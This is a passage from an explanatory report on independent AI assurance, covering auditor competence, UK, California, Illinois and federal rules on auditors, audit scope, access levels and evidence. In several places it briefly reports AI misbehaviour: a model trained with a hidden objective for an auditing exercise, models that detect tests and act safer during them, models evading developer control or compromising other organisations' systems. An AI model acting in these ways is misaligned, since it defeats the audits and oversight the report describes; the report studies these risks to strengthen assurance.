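An independent assurer who cannot tell a good test from a bad one is of little use. Assessing the triage tool requires understanding emergency medicine, working out how many patients the test needs, and knowing how such models fail. One person will rarely have all three skills. Desai similarly argues that, for frontier models, technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither background qualifies a person to assess everything.

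Buyers can look at qualifications, past work and accreditation. They should ask for the names and experience of the people who will do the job, since a well-known firm may send trainees. It also helps to see a report in which the assurer found a serious fault. The more clients a firm has assessed without finding one, the less likely it is that all their systems were sound.

Medical laboratories take proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends them samples whose contents it already knows and checks their answers. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a similar exercise with AI. A team at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four other teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, but the fourth had less access to the model and its training data, so a fair test of competence would have to give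 every assurer the same access. Regular exercises of this kind would give buyers better evidence of competence than a certificate of attendance at a course, though somebody would have to keep building new faulty models as assurers learned to spot the old ones.

### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out three ways to make good assurers easier to recognise: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use (such as a method for bias audits), and accrediting firms.

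The government chose to begin with individuals because it judged the market too immature for certifying processes or accrediting firms. Many standards for testing AI are new, so certifying a process now could suggest agreement that does not exist and stop firms from updating their methods. According to the roadmap, certification under the Common Criteria, a scheme for security products, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Accreditation is also difficult because UKAS needs standards to assess firms against, and there are still few for AI assurance.

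These are good reasons for delay, but registering individuals does not solve the underlying problem. A register also needs standards for what a competent person should know, and the roadmap acknowledges that nobody is sure what combination of skills assurers need. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that all AI auditors need to understand risks, regulation and the sector they work in, and that firms mostly train their own staff because useful courses are scarce or expensive. A register also does little about who pays, so a well-qualified person in a firm that depends on one client is under the same pressure as before.

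The roadmap puts the UK market at more than 524 companies, about 12,500 jobs and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. It forecasts £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. These figures are a poor guide to the supply of independent assurers. The roadmap counts only 161 UK-based assurance firms and describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. It also notes that no existing certificate in AI assurance skills comes from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

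Keir Starmer's government published the roadmap and has since left office, but the work has continued. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium under BCS, the professional body for IT, to build the foundations of a profession. On 30 November Buckley wrote that delivery of the roadmap was "well underway". That is good evidence that the plan still stands, though Buckley's organisation, techUK, leads the consortium's industry advisory group.

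According to BCS, the consortium should produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a registration process in its first year. It will also set out what information assurers need and recommend next steps for the profession. Its members include UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the British Standards Institution (BSI). BSI sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, so it will help define competence for its own staff. Most professions start with this kind of overlap, and it is a reason to include members such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has no such service to protect.

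Until the register exists, a British buyer has to judge the people individually. Even afterwards, registration will be voluntary unless a later government makes it compulsory.

### California's register of AI auditors

California's approach is more compulsory. Two laws that took their final form on 9 September 2026 deal with people who assess AI. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering.

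The ban applies only to covered audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A hospital that privately hires a firm to measure the triage tool's miss rate may therefore fall outside it.

To register, auditors supply their contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and their standard procedures, and pay a fee. They do not take an exam. They must staff each audit with people who together have the necessary skills, but the agency does not have to verify this before it issues a registration number. Auditors must show the number on their advertisements. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, and buyers would do well to read it, because an official number looks much like a licence.

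The rules on conflicts are stronger. A registered auditor may not:

- take on an audit when a financial, business or employment link would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee for the audit does not count by itself
- evaluate a system or control that it materially designed, built or ran for the client
- assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the matter under audit
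- let anyone working on the audit seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client at the same time

The last rule is weaker than in earlier drafts, which barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after finishing the audit. In 2025 a committee of the California State Assembly proposed amendments to restrict such moves further. Under the enacted text, an auditor can seek a job with the client days after signing the report.

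An auditor who hopes for a job with a client can go easy on it without telling anyone. A waiting period before the auditor can take such a job makes the reward more distant and less certain. American law has used one for listed companies since 2002, barring an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm during the previous year. The case against a waiting period in AI is that developers are among the main employers of people with the relevant skills, so a young specialist might refuse audit work if it closed off the best-paid jobs for a year.

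Licensed accountants and their firms must register like other auditors, but the law treats them as meeting California's rules on independence and report content if they follow their own professional standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates, whereas other auditors risk removal from the register and referral to the attorney general. The exemption spares accountants from following two overlapping codes, and their own code covers competence as well as conflicts of interest. But the exemption also relies on an accountancy board to judge whether an accountant understood an AI system well enough to audit it.

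The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told a committee that the bill was premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. Bennett warned that a register without such standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and breed distrust. Her criticism of the register has some merit, since bad auditors can register too, but the register also gives people a place to report misconduct. The criticism is less persuasive against the conflict-of-interest rules, because it is clear even without a technical standard for AI that a firm should not audit its own work.

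The second law may supply some of the missing standards. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires the same agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs) by 1 January 2028. IVOs are AI auditors that have shown the agency they have expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may accept market-rate pay from the company it assesses, but the amount may not depend on the result. It must report any changes in its funding each year.

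No company has to hire an IVO, but earlier versions of the bill gave companies a strong reason to. The first would have let a developer sued for injury or damage use certification as a defence. A later version would have made courts presume that a developer with a certified product had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit under one of its standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This change reduces demand for IVOs. But a certificate that protects a company from lawsuits is very valuable even if the check behind it was careless, so weakening that protection also reduces the temptation to look for the most lenient IVO.

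### Virginia and the federal proposals

Virginia considered licensing IVOs. As introduced, HB 797 would have had firms apply to a state agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), instead ordered the commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and report by 1 November 2026. The commission was to examine licensing only if it recommended a framework.

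Illinois has done more to create demand for audits. Its SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to commission an independent audit every year, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed licensing the assessors and requiring the largest developers to use them. They included the proposal in a June 2026 discussion draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), and in a separate bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. The House referred that bill to its committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

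| Measure | Status | What assessors need | Must developers use them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Law; register due by January 2029 | Registration | No, but covered audits need a registered auditor |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Designation as an IVO | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law; study due November 2026 | Nothing yet | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Independence from the developer | Yes, every year for frontier developers |
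| Federal discussion draft | Published June 2026 | A federal licence | Yes, twice a year for those with revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Referred to House committees in July 2026 | A federal licence | Yes, for very large developers |

The June draft would require applicants for a licence to disclose their funding, show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing each kind of catastrophic risk. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified proved inadequately safe. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praises the same feature in the FRONTIER Act because it lets competing firms improve their methods while holding them accountable for the results.

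Revocation would work less well for the rare events the draft covers, those that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, than for frequent ones. A careless IVO could verify unsafe models for years without such an event, and during that time nobody could tell it from a careful one by results alone. Developers would also choose their own IVO, so the careless one might attract more business. Under the draft, the director could partly address this by ordering an extra audit to reproduce an IVO's findings. These audits would be close to the backchecks in Gujarat, and they would be more useful if the director ordered them at random as well as when something looked wrong.

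The draft also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless the IVO committed wilful misconduct. This would make it easier for small firms to enter a business in which one error could bankrupt them, but it would also remove one reason to be careful. The protection covers claims over losses from a catastrophe, so it would not obviously stop a developer from suing an IVO over an unfavourable report, which is the kind of lawsuit the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories were worried about.

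Even if Congress passed the draft unchanged, this part would expire after three years unless lawmakers renewed it. Developers would have a year to arrange the first audit, which would leave time for about five rounds. A firm might hesitate to hire specialists for a licence guaranteed for such a short time.

### Whether strict rules leave enough experts

Every independence rule disqualifies somebody, and AI has few qualified people to begin with. UK assurance firms report trouble finding staff with the full range of skills. Public bodies also pay less, a problem Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention even while crediting the AI Security Institute with attracting top talent. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have anticipated the shortage, since the bill has the Government Accountability Office monitor the market's capacity, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. If the rules exclude the only people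 who understand a model, an independent assurer could miss the main danger.

How serious this is depends on the rule. Suppose a country has 30 people who can competently test whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon, and all of them left one of six developers within the past year, five from each. A rule like California's, which keeps people from auditing their own recent work for a former employer, would leave at least 25 for any audit. A rule that requires independence from the whole AI industry could leave none. The June draft uses the wider wording, so its effect would depend heavily on how the director interpreted it.

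Rules on payment and self-review disqualify far fewer people. A ban on pay that depends on the result excludes a type of contract but no experts. A ban on reviewing one's own work keeps a firm out of only that one job. The results from Gujarat are encouraging because the new rules led auditors already in the market to report more truthfully. The objection is therefore a poor reason to relax either rule.

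The need for people who understand the model is a reason to be flexible about assessors' past employment. A specialist who recently left the developer could explain the model to the assessment team without having a vote on the conclusion. The report would name the specialist and disclose the connection, and someone with no such tie would sign it. This arrangement is weaker than full independence, since the team may rely heavily on the one person who understands the model. But disclosure lets readers discount the conclusion if they wish, which they cannot do when an assurer hides the connection.

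The shortage is much less of an excuse for the triage tool. Plenty of statisticians and emergency doctors have never worked for the vendor, and it is not hard for them to calculate the miss rate once they have the records. If the vendor claims that only its usual testing firm can do the job, the hospital should ask which part of the work others could not do, and hire someone else for the rest.

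## Setting the scope, the criteria and the assurer's access

After the hospital has chosen its assurer, the two still have to agree on the question, what would count as a good answer and what the assurer may see. This is fairly easy for the triage tool, because most people can agree on what it means to miss an urgent patient, but most worries about AI start out much vaguer.

### Turning a worry into a question

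Suppose a school district wants to put a general-purpose chatbot on pupils' laptops, and parents ask, "Is this chatbot safe for teenagers?" An assurer can't answer that yet, because "safe" could refer to sexual content, medical advice, emotional dependence and much else, and a chatbot may handle one well and another badly. The district decides it is most worried that the chatbot might encourage or help a pupil to self-harm. It must then make five more choices, each of which leaves something out of the assessment.

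| Choice | What the assurer will examine | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | The whole app on a teenager's account, with the default filters and settings | Pupils who sign up with an adult's birth date; other apps that use the same model |
| Version | The release of 1 September | Every later update |
| Period | 1 September to 30 November | Harm that builds up over a year or more |
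| Population | Users aged 13 to 17 who write in English | Younger children who use the app anyway; pupils who write in Spanish |
| Pass mark | Harmful replies in at most one in 1,000 conversations with users who show signs of risk | How bad each harmful reply is |

The assurer can check a claim this narrow. To conclude with 95% confidence that the app meets the pass mark, the assurer needs about 3,000 test conversations with no harmful replies, or about 4,750 with only one.

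The pass mark is also a value judgement. If 500,000 teenagers a year had such a conversation with the chatbot, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 500 harmful replies. A limit of one in 10,000 would cut that to 50, but the assurer would need 30,000 conversations with no harmful replies, and a competent person would have to judge each one. The district and the parents should choose the limit, since they will bear the consequences.

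The test conversations also have to resemble real ones. The assurer can't ethically experiment on teenagers in crisis, so adults or software must stand in for them. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a test of five-message exchanges would reveal little about how safe the chatbot is for a pupil who talks to it every night. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and a fixed pass mark has the same weakness.

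In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) check whether a claim goes beyond its evidence by asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI's ability to reason. The same problem would arise if the school's chatbot passed the narrow test above and its developer then advertised it as "independently verified safe for teens".

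An audit with a narrow scope can mislead even when nobody exaggerates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "abstraction error", where an audit is right about what it examined but wrong about the risk that matters. The paper describes four ways this happens. An assurer may examine a company's flagship product but not a riskier internal model. The company may switch on a new tool or relax a filter after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries them out in small steps as an agent. Or a company may protect its public service well but leave the model itself exposed to theft.

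Brundage and colleagues conclude that the whole company is the best unit to examine. That makes sense for a government worried about theft or about models the public never sees. It is less helpful to the school district, which must accept or reject one app and would learn little about it from a report on the developer's computing hardware. The narrow question is more useful to the district, provided the parents also see the right-hand column of the table.

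### Where the criteria come from

An assurer can take criteria from the law, published standards or the developer's own policy. Laws bind every company they cover and carry penalties, but legislators tend to write general duties without numbers, and they also leave out whole subjects. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks covered by several texts and found that the California and New York laws on frontier AI do not cover emotional dependence on AI or the facilitation of self-harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and companies' own policies partly cover these risks. The school's assurer therefore could not take a pass mark from either state law.

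Published standards make results comparable across companies, but committees take years to write them. A developer's own policy is usually more specific and more current. Some lawmakers want to make such policies compulsory. As introduced, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, an Illinois bill by Representative Daniel Didech, would require large chatbot providers to publish a child protection plan and comply with it. The school's assurer could then use the plan as criteria, although the provider would have written it.

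A company audited against its own rules can pass by promising little, as with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Suppose one developer promises that its chatbot will offer a crisis line whenever a teenager mentions self-harm, and the chatbot does so 95% of the time. A rival promises this only when a teenager says they plan to die that day, and its chatbot always complies. Only the rival gets a clean report, though the first chatbot may protect more teenagers. A developer that expects an audit therefore has a reason to weaken its policy beforehand.

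Such audits still have some value because they can expose a company that publishes an impressive policy and ignores it. Outsiders can also compare published policies and criticise the weak ones. With very new models, the developer may be the only one that knows enough to write detailed rules.

An assurer does not have to accept the company's rules. Under ISAE 3000, the assurer must decide whether the criteria are suitable before taking the job, and a teenage safety policy that omitted self-harm would fail because it was incomplete. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measurements and to check companies against regulations and industry best practices as well as company policies. The school district could ask adolescent psychiatrists to define a harmful reply, then hold the developer to its own policy wherever that is stricter than the psychiatrists' definition.

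### The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act

Illinois has chosen a mixture, in which the law lists the topics and each company writes its own rules on them. The state Senate approved SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar. Illinois became the third state with a law of this type, after California and New York. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the compulsory independent audit the law's most notable addition.

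The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the audit on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Compute is easier to measure than danger, but as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the compute threshold.

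The Act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that, in 60 separate conversations, encouraged 60 teenagers to harm themselves would not meet this definition.

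Each company has to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe how the company:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses its models against them
- applies safeguards and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- protects unreleased models from theft
- responds to safety incidents
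- manages the risks of its internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight

It must also cover the use of recognised standards, internal governance and when to update the framework. The Act does not set the thresholds, so a company could set them high and still comply.

**What the auditor examines.** Every year the company has to hire a third party to audit its compliance with this part of the Act. Besides the framework, this part requires the company to publish a report with each new model, to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and not to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor has to report whether the company "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, but the Act does not require the auditor to test a model.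 The auditor's report must also cover the methods used, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor has to sign it.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. "Materials" clearly covers documents, but it is arguable whether it also covers the model itself or interviews with staff.

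**Conflicts of interest.** Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. Unlike California's AB 1405, the Act does not expressly ban auditors from reviewing their own work. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat.

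Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and any information whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break the law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

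**Penalties.** A company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if it skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework or makes a forbidden false statement. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. A poor audit report is not itself a violation, but a finding that the company broke its framework would give the attorney general grounds to sue.

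The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date that Digital Policy Alert lists, and from then on large developers need to have filed a disclosure statement with the state. They must publish a framework from 1 January 2028, and hire an auditor from that date or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the 30 days run only from receipt of the report, so the first results may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. If a federal law required equivalent audits and incident reports by then, Illinois could let companies comply with that law instead.

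### Four degrees of access

The most basic form of access is sending a system queries and reading the replies. This is often enough to prove that a fault exists, and enough to estimate how often a particular version fails, if the test queries resemble real ones. It may be nearly enough for the school's question. But Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, points out that companies can restrict users' accounts, and that many block certain requests to stop researchers from uncovering safety problems. An assurer who sends 3,000 messages about self-harm from an ordinary account could quickly lose the account, so the contract should guarantee access.

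An assurer also learns little from queries about why a system behaves well. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, warns of "evaluation awareness", in which a model distinguishes a test from real use and behaves more safely during the test. A deceptive model could therefore appear harmless to anyone who saw only its replies.

An assurer with access to a model's internals, often called white-box access, can examine the calculations behind a reply, retrain the model to draw out hidden abilities, or run it without its safety filters to see the worst it could do. Partial, or grey-box, access might include the model's written reasoning but not its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Internals may contain signs that the model has recognised a test, but methods for interpreting them are imperfect, and even a perfect understanding of one model would not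 show whether the company had released that model or a different one.

Documents and interviews fill that gap. An assurer with the full list of tests can find out whether the company published only the tests with favourable results. Incident reports, meeting notes and release checklists show whether managers followed the policy when it was inconvenient. Staff can explain what the documents omit, if they feel free to talk. Illinois protects them somewhat better than California does. Neither state includes auditors among the people to whom safety staff may report dangers, but a separate Illinois amendment forbids employers to punish anyone who discloses a violation of the Act in good faith, no matter whom they tell. Documents and interviews still can't rule out a secret that nobody wrote down or mentioned.

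An assurer has the deepest access when it works inside the company while the model is being built. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only finished models could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it, and many risks depend on the monitoring and procedures around the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. Holz, who does not have that interest, makes a similar point in *Who checks what AI can do?* When OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had compromised other organisations' systems, nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what had happened.

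AI companies have begun to give independent evaluators internal access, on varying terms. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "embedded" what an evaluator could see, and even an evaluator with a desk and a staff badge may miss a project that nobody mentions.

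### The AI assurance levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of frontier companies. Higher levels require more time and access, and the auditor takes less on trust. The cost figures are the group's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor should catch | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
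| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, a few internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across departments | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
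| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their internals, all relevant staff and decisions, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

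After three weeks of queries, an auditor at AAL-1 might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. AAL-4 is meant for situations as tense as arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 was achievable by mid-2026, but that AAL-3 would take until at least early 2027 and AAL-4 until late 2027, even with heavy investment. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, although three of them work at METR. They admit that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards.

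The scale makes auditors disclose what they took on trust, which a statement that they "found no problems" does not. But it combines the auditor's confidence with how much of the company they examined. An assurer who tested the school's chatbot with 30,000 well-designed conversations could be very sure of one narrow claim, yet the work would rank no higher than AAL-1. The levels suit someone deciding whether to trust a developer as a whole. A buyer with a specific question should define the claim first, then ask for the access needed to test it.

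Illinois's maximum fine for skipping a first audit is $1 million, roughly the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit. A company that cared only about money would have little reason to commission a thorough audit until the $3 million maximum applied, though it would have to explain to customers why it had broken the law.

### Why access is not yet evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results of outside evaluation useful, now that key companies have promised to let evaluators in. An evaluator could spend six months inside a company, read thousands of documents and leave with only a general impression that the staff are conscientious. To turn access into evidence, the evaluator needs a claim to check, a method that could prove it wrong, and a record that others can review.

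Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the work around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. Suppose a developer claims that a monitoring system reviews every task its AI agents carry out inside the company. The evaluator could pick 200 tasks from the computing records and look for a monitoring log for each. One missing log would disprove the claim. If all 200 had logs, the monitoring might still miss up to about 1.5% of tasks, so the evaluator should report that figure rather than endorse the claim. The sample has to come from the computing records because the monitoring team's list would omit any task the monitoring system never saw.

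A claim-based evaluation has the same weakness as a company's own policy, since the developer may offer only claims it expects to pass. Evaluators therefore need the right to add claims and investigate unexpected results. They also need time and staff. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, reports that independent evaluators lack the time and model access for rigorous tests. Apollo adds that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

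### Secrets, and how to protect them

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen. An assurer who works for several rivals might carry ideas from one to another. Some information about a model's weaknesses would help attackers. Some of the school's evidence might be teenagers' private conversations.

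Companies in other industries manage similar risks during acquisitions. The buyer often sends a "clean team" into a "clean room", an isolated place or computer system where the team can study the seller's secrets without passing them to colleagues who could exploit them. An AI developer can likewise divide sensitive subjects among different assurers, hold them liable for leaks, and make them work on its premises or on monitored laptops. These measures protect documents fairly well but require some extra time and travel.

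*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that assurers also need to keep some test questions secret. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, might protect both the test and the model by running the test inside it and releasing only the result. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use. For the largest models, developers and assurers still depend mostly on contracts and supervision.

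Precautions that limit what auditors can write down or keep can damage the audit, because auditing standards generally expect auditors to keep records from which an experienced colleague could follow their work. Illinois requires audits to be consistent with such standards, yet lets companies restrict note-taking and the keeping of materials. One way to reconcile the two is to lock the working papers in the company's building and guarantee access to the auditor and anyone who later reviews the audit.

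A published report can also reveal secrets that the assurer otherwise handled carefully. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, and that evaluators should study the confidential material and share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is reasonable, but readers then have to trust the evaluators instead of the company. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, advises evaluators to give enough information for people to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. A redacted report can still do this if the company removes only dangerous details, but the company may be tempted to remove embarrassing ones too.

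Brundage and colleagues propose tiered disclosure, in which the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, get the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The public then depends on someone who sees the full report to check that the redactions are honest. It is unclear who would do this in Illinois, because the Act gives state officials access to the report "with redactions" but also exempts unredacted copies in their possession from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests they might obtain some. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wants the safety benchmarks themselves to be public and interpretable. Anyone could then check the results, but developers could also train their models to pass, so public tests work best alongside secret ones.

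Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without an adequate reason. Accountants follow a related rule, qualifying their opinion or declining to give one when they cannot get evidence that matters. Suppose the chatbot's developer lets the school's assurer test the model but not the filters on teenagers' accounts. An honest assurer would tell the district that the developer withheld the filters and that the parents' question is still unanswered, rather than quietly change the question to one about the model alone and report a pass.

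## Testing the claims and weighing the evidence

Suppose a retail chain uses an AI tool to screen job applications. The chain claims that a recruiter reviews every application the tool rejects before the applicant hears anything, and that the tool treats different groups of applicants alike. Once the scope is settled and an assurer has adequate access, they can check these claims by reading documents, interviewing people, tracing controls from policy to records, testing the system, and examining the outcomes of its use. Each kind of evidence can be misleading, so the UK government advises combining several techniques, with fewer for low-risk uses.

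### Documents and interviews

Documents prove what an organisation intended and, if the dates are reliable, what it knew at the time. The chain's written policy proves that somebody decided recruiters should review rejections, but not that they do. Staff write some documents mainly for assurers to read, so documents made for another purpose are often more revealing. Suppose the staffing records show two recruiters spending half their time on reviews, about 150 hours a month between them, while the tool rejects 12,000 applications a month. They would have to review one every 45 seconds. This gives the assurer good reason to doubt that the policy works, even before looking at any reviews.

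Interviews can uncover things that nobody writes down. For *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had worked on two AI projects. A designer of one, a tool for tagging business documents, described "building something that no one was asking for", which an assurer would be unlikely to learn from the project plan.

But people forget, change jobs and protect themselves. Both projects had lost staff, and one interviewee struggled to answer questions about work done long before. People also tend to recite the rule when asked what they do, especially in front of their manager. An assurer will learn more by asking a recruiter to show the last rejection they overturned than by asking whether they review rejections. An awkward admission usually deserves more weight than a reassurance, because the speaker has less to gain from it.

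### Controls traced from policy to record

Accountants first test whether a control is well designed, then whether it worked over time, as in the two types of SOC 2 report. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal infrastructure for AI, applies the same sequence to AI systems. It also proposes that auditors check a system's records for integrity and completeness, because the audited organisation produced them.

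If the chain's recruiters see only the tool's score and not the application, they cannot spot the tool's mistakes, so the control fails no matter how careful they are. If the design is sound, the assurer can follow one rejection from the application to the email, then draw a sample.

The sample should come from the rejection emails, since a skipped review leaves no entry in the review log. Sampling the log as well can reveal invented entries, which have no matching application.

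If the assurer picks 60 rejection emails at random and finds a logged review for every one, up to about 5% of all rejections could still lack a review, by the formula for rare failures explained below. A log entry proves only that somebody clicked a button. If the log's timestamps show that a recruiter confirmed 40 rejections in one minute, the recruiter probably did not read those applications.

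### System tests and outcomes in use

A system test can establish what causes a result, which a document or an interview can't, because the assurer can change one thing and hold everything else constant. If the tool repeatedly scores the same CV differently under two names, the name is causing the difference.

A test result covers only the conditions of the test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that must stay accurate when its images contain noise. The tester adds the specified noise to the test images and measures the accuracy. A pass is good evidence that the classifier can handle that kind of noise, but it may reveal little about how the classifier handles fog or a dirty lens.

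Testers also often examine parts of a system separately. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed work on auditing whole AI systems and found that many of the audits used existing evaluation tools to gather evidence about components. It concluded that these audits resembled evaluations more than formal audits, partly because over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. In the retail chain's case, the ranking model might treat everyone alike when given clean text, while the software that extracts text from CVs garbles names with accents. To catch this, the assurer should submit test applications through the careers website.

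Data on outcomes in use show what happened to real people when the website, the tool and the recruiters worked together. The data come from monitoring after release, so they are only as good as that monitoring. They also mix the tool's effects with those of everything else that changed. If the share of women among new staff rises after the chain introduces the tool, the cause could be a new advertising campaign. A comparison with shops that do not yet use the tool would help, especially if the chain chose at random which shops started first.

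*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) cites critiques of early audits under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These critiques found that formal reports can be weak when the criteria and the relevance of the evidence are poorly specified. An assurer can test the relevance of each item by asking whether it would look different if the claim were false. A signed policy adds little support for the claim that recruiters follow it, because it would look the same if they didn't. A random sample of rejection emails is more useful because it would probably look different if recruiters weren't following the policy.

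### A bias test

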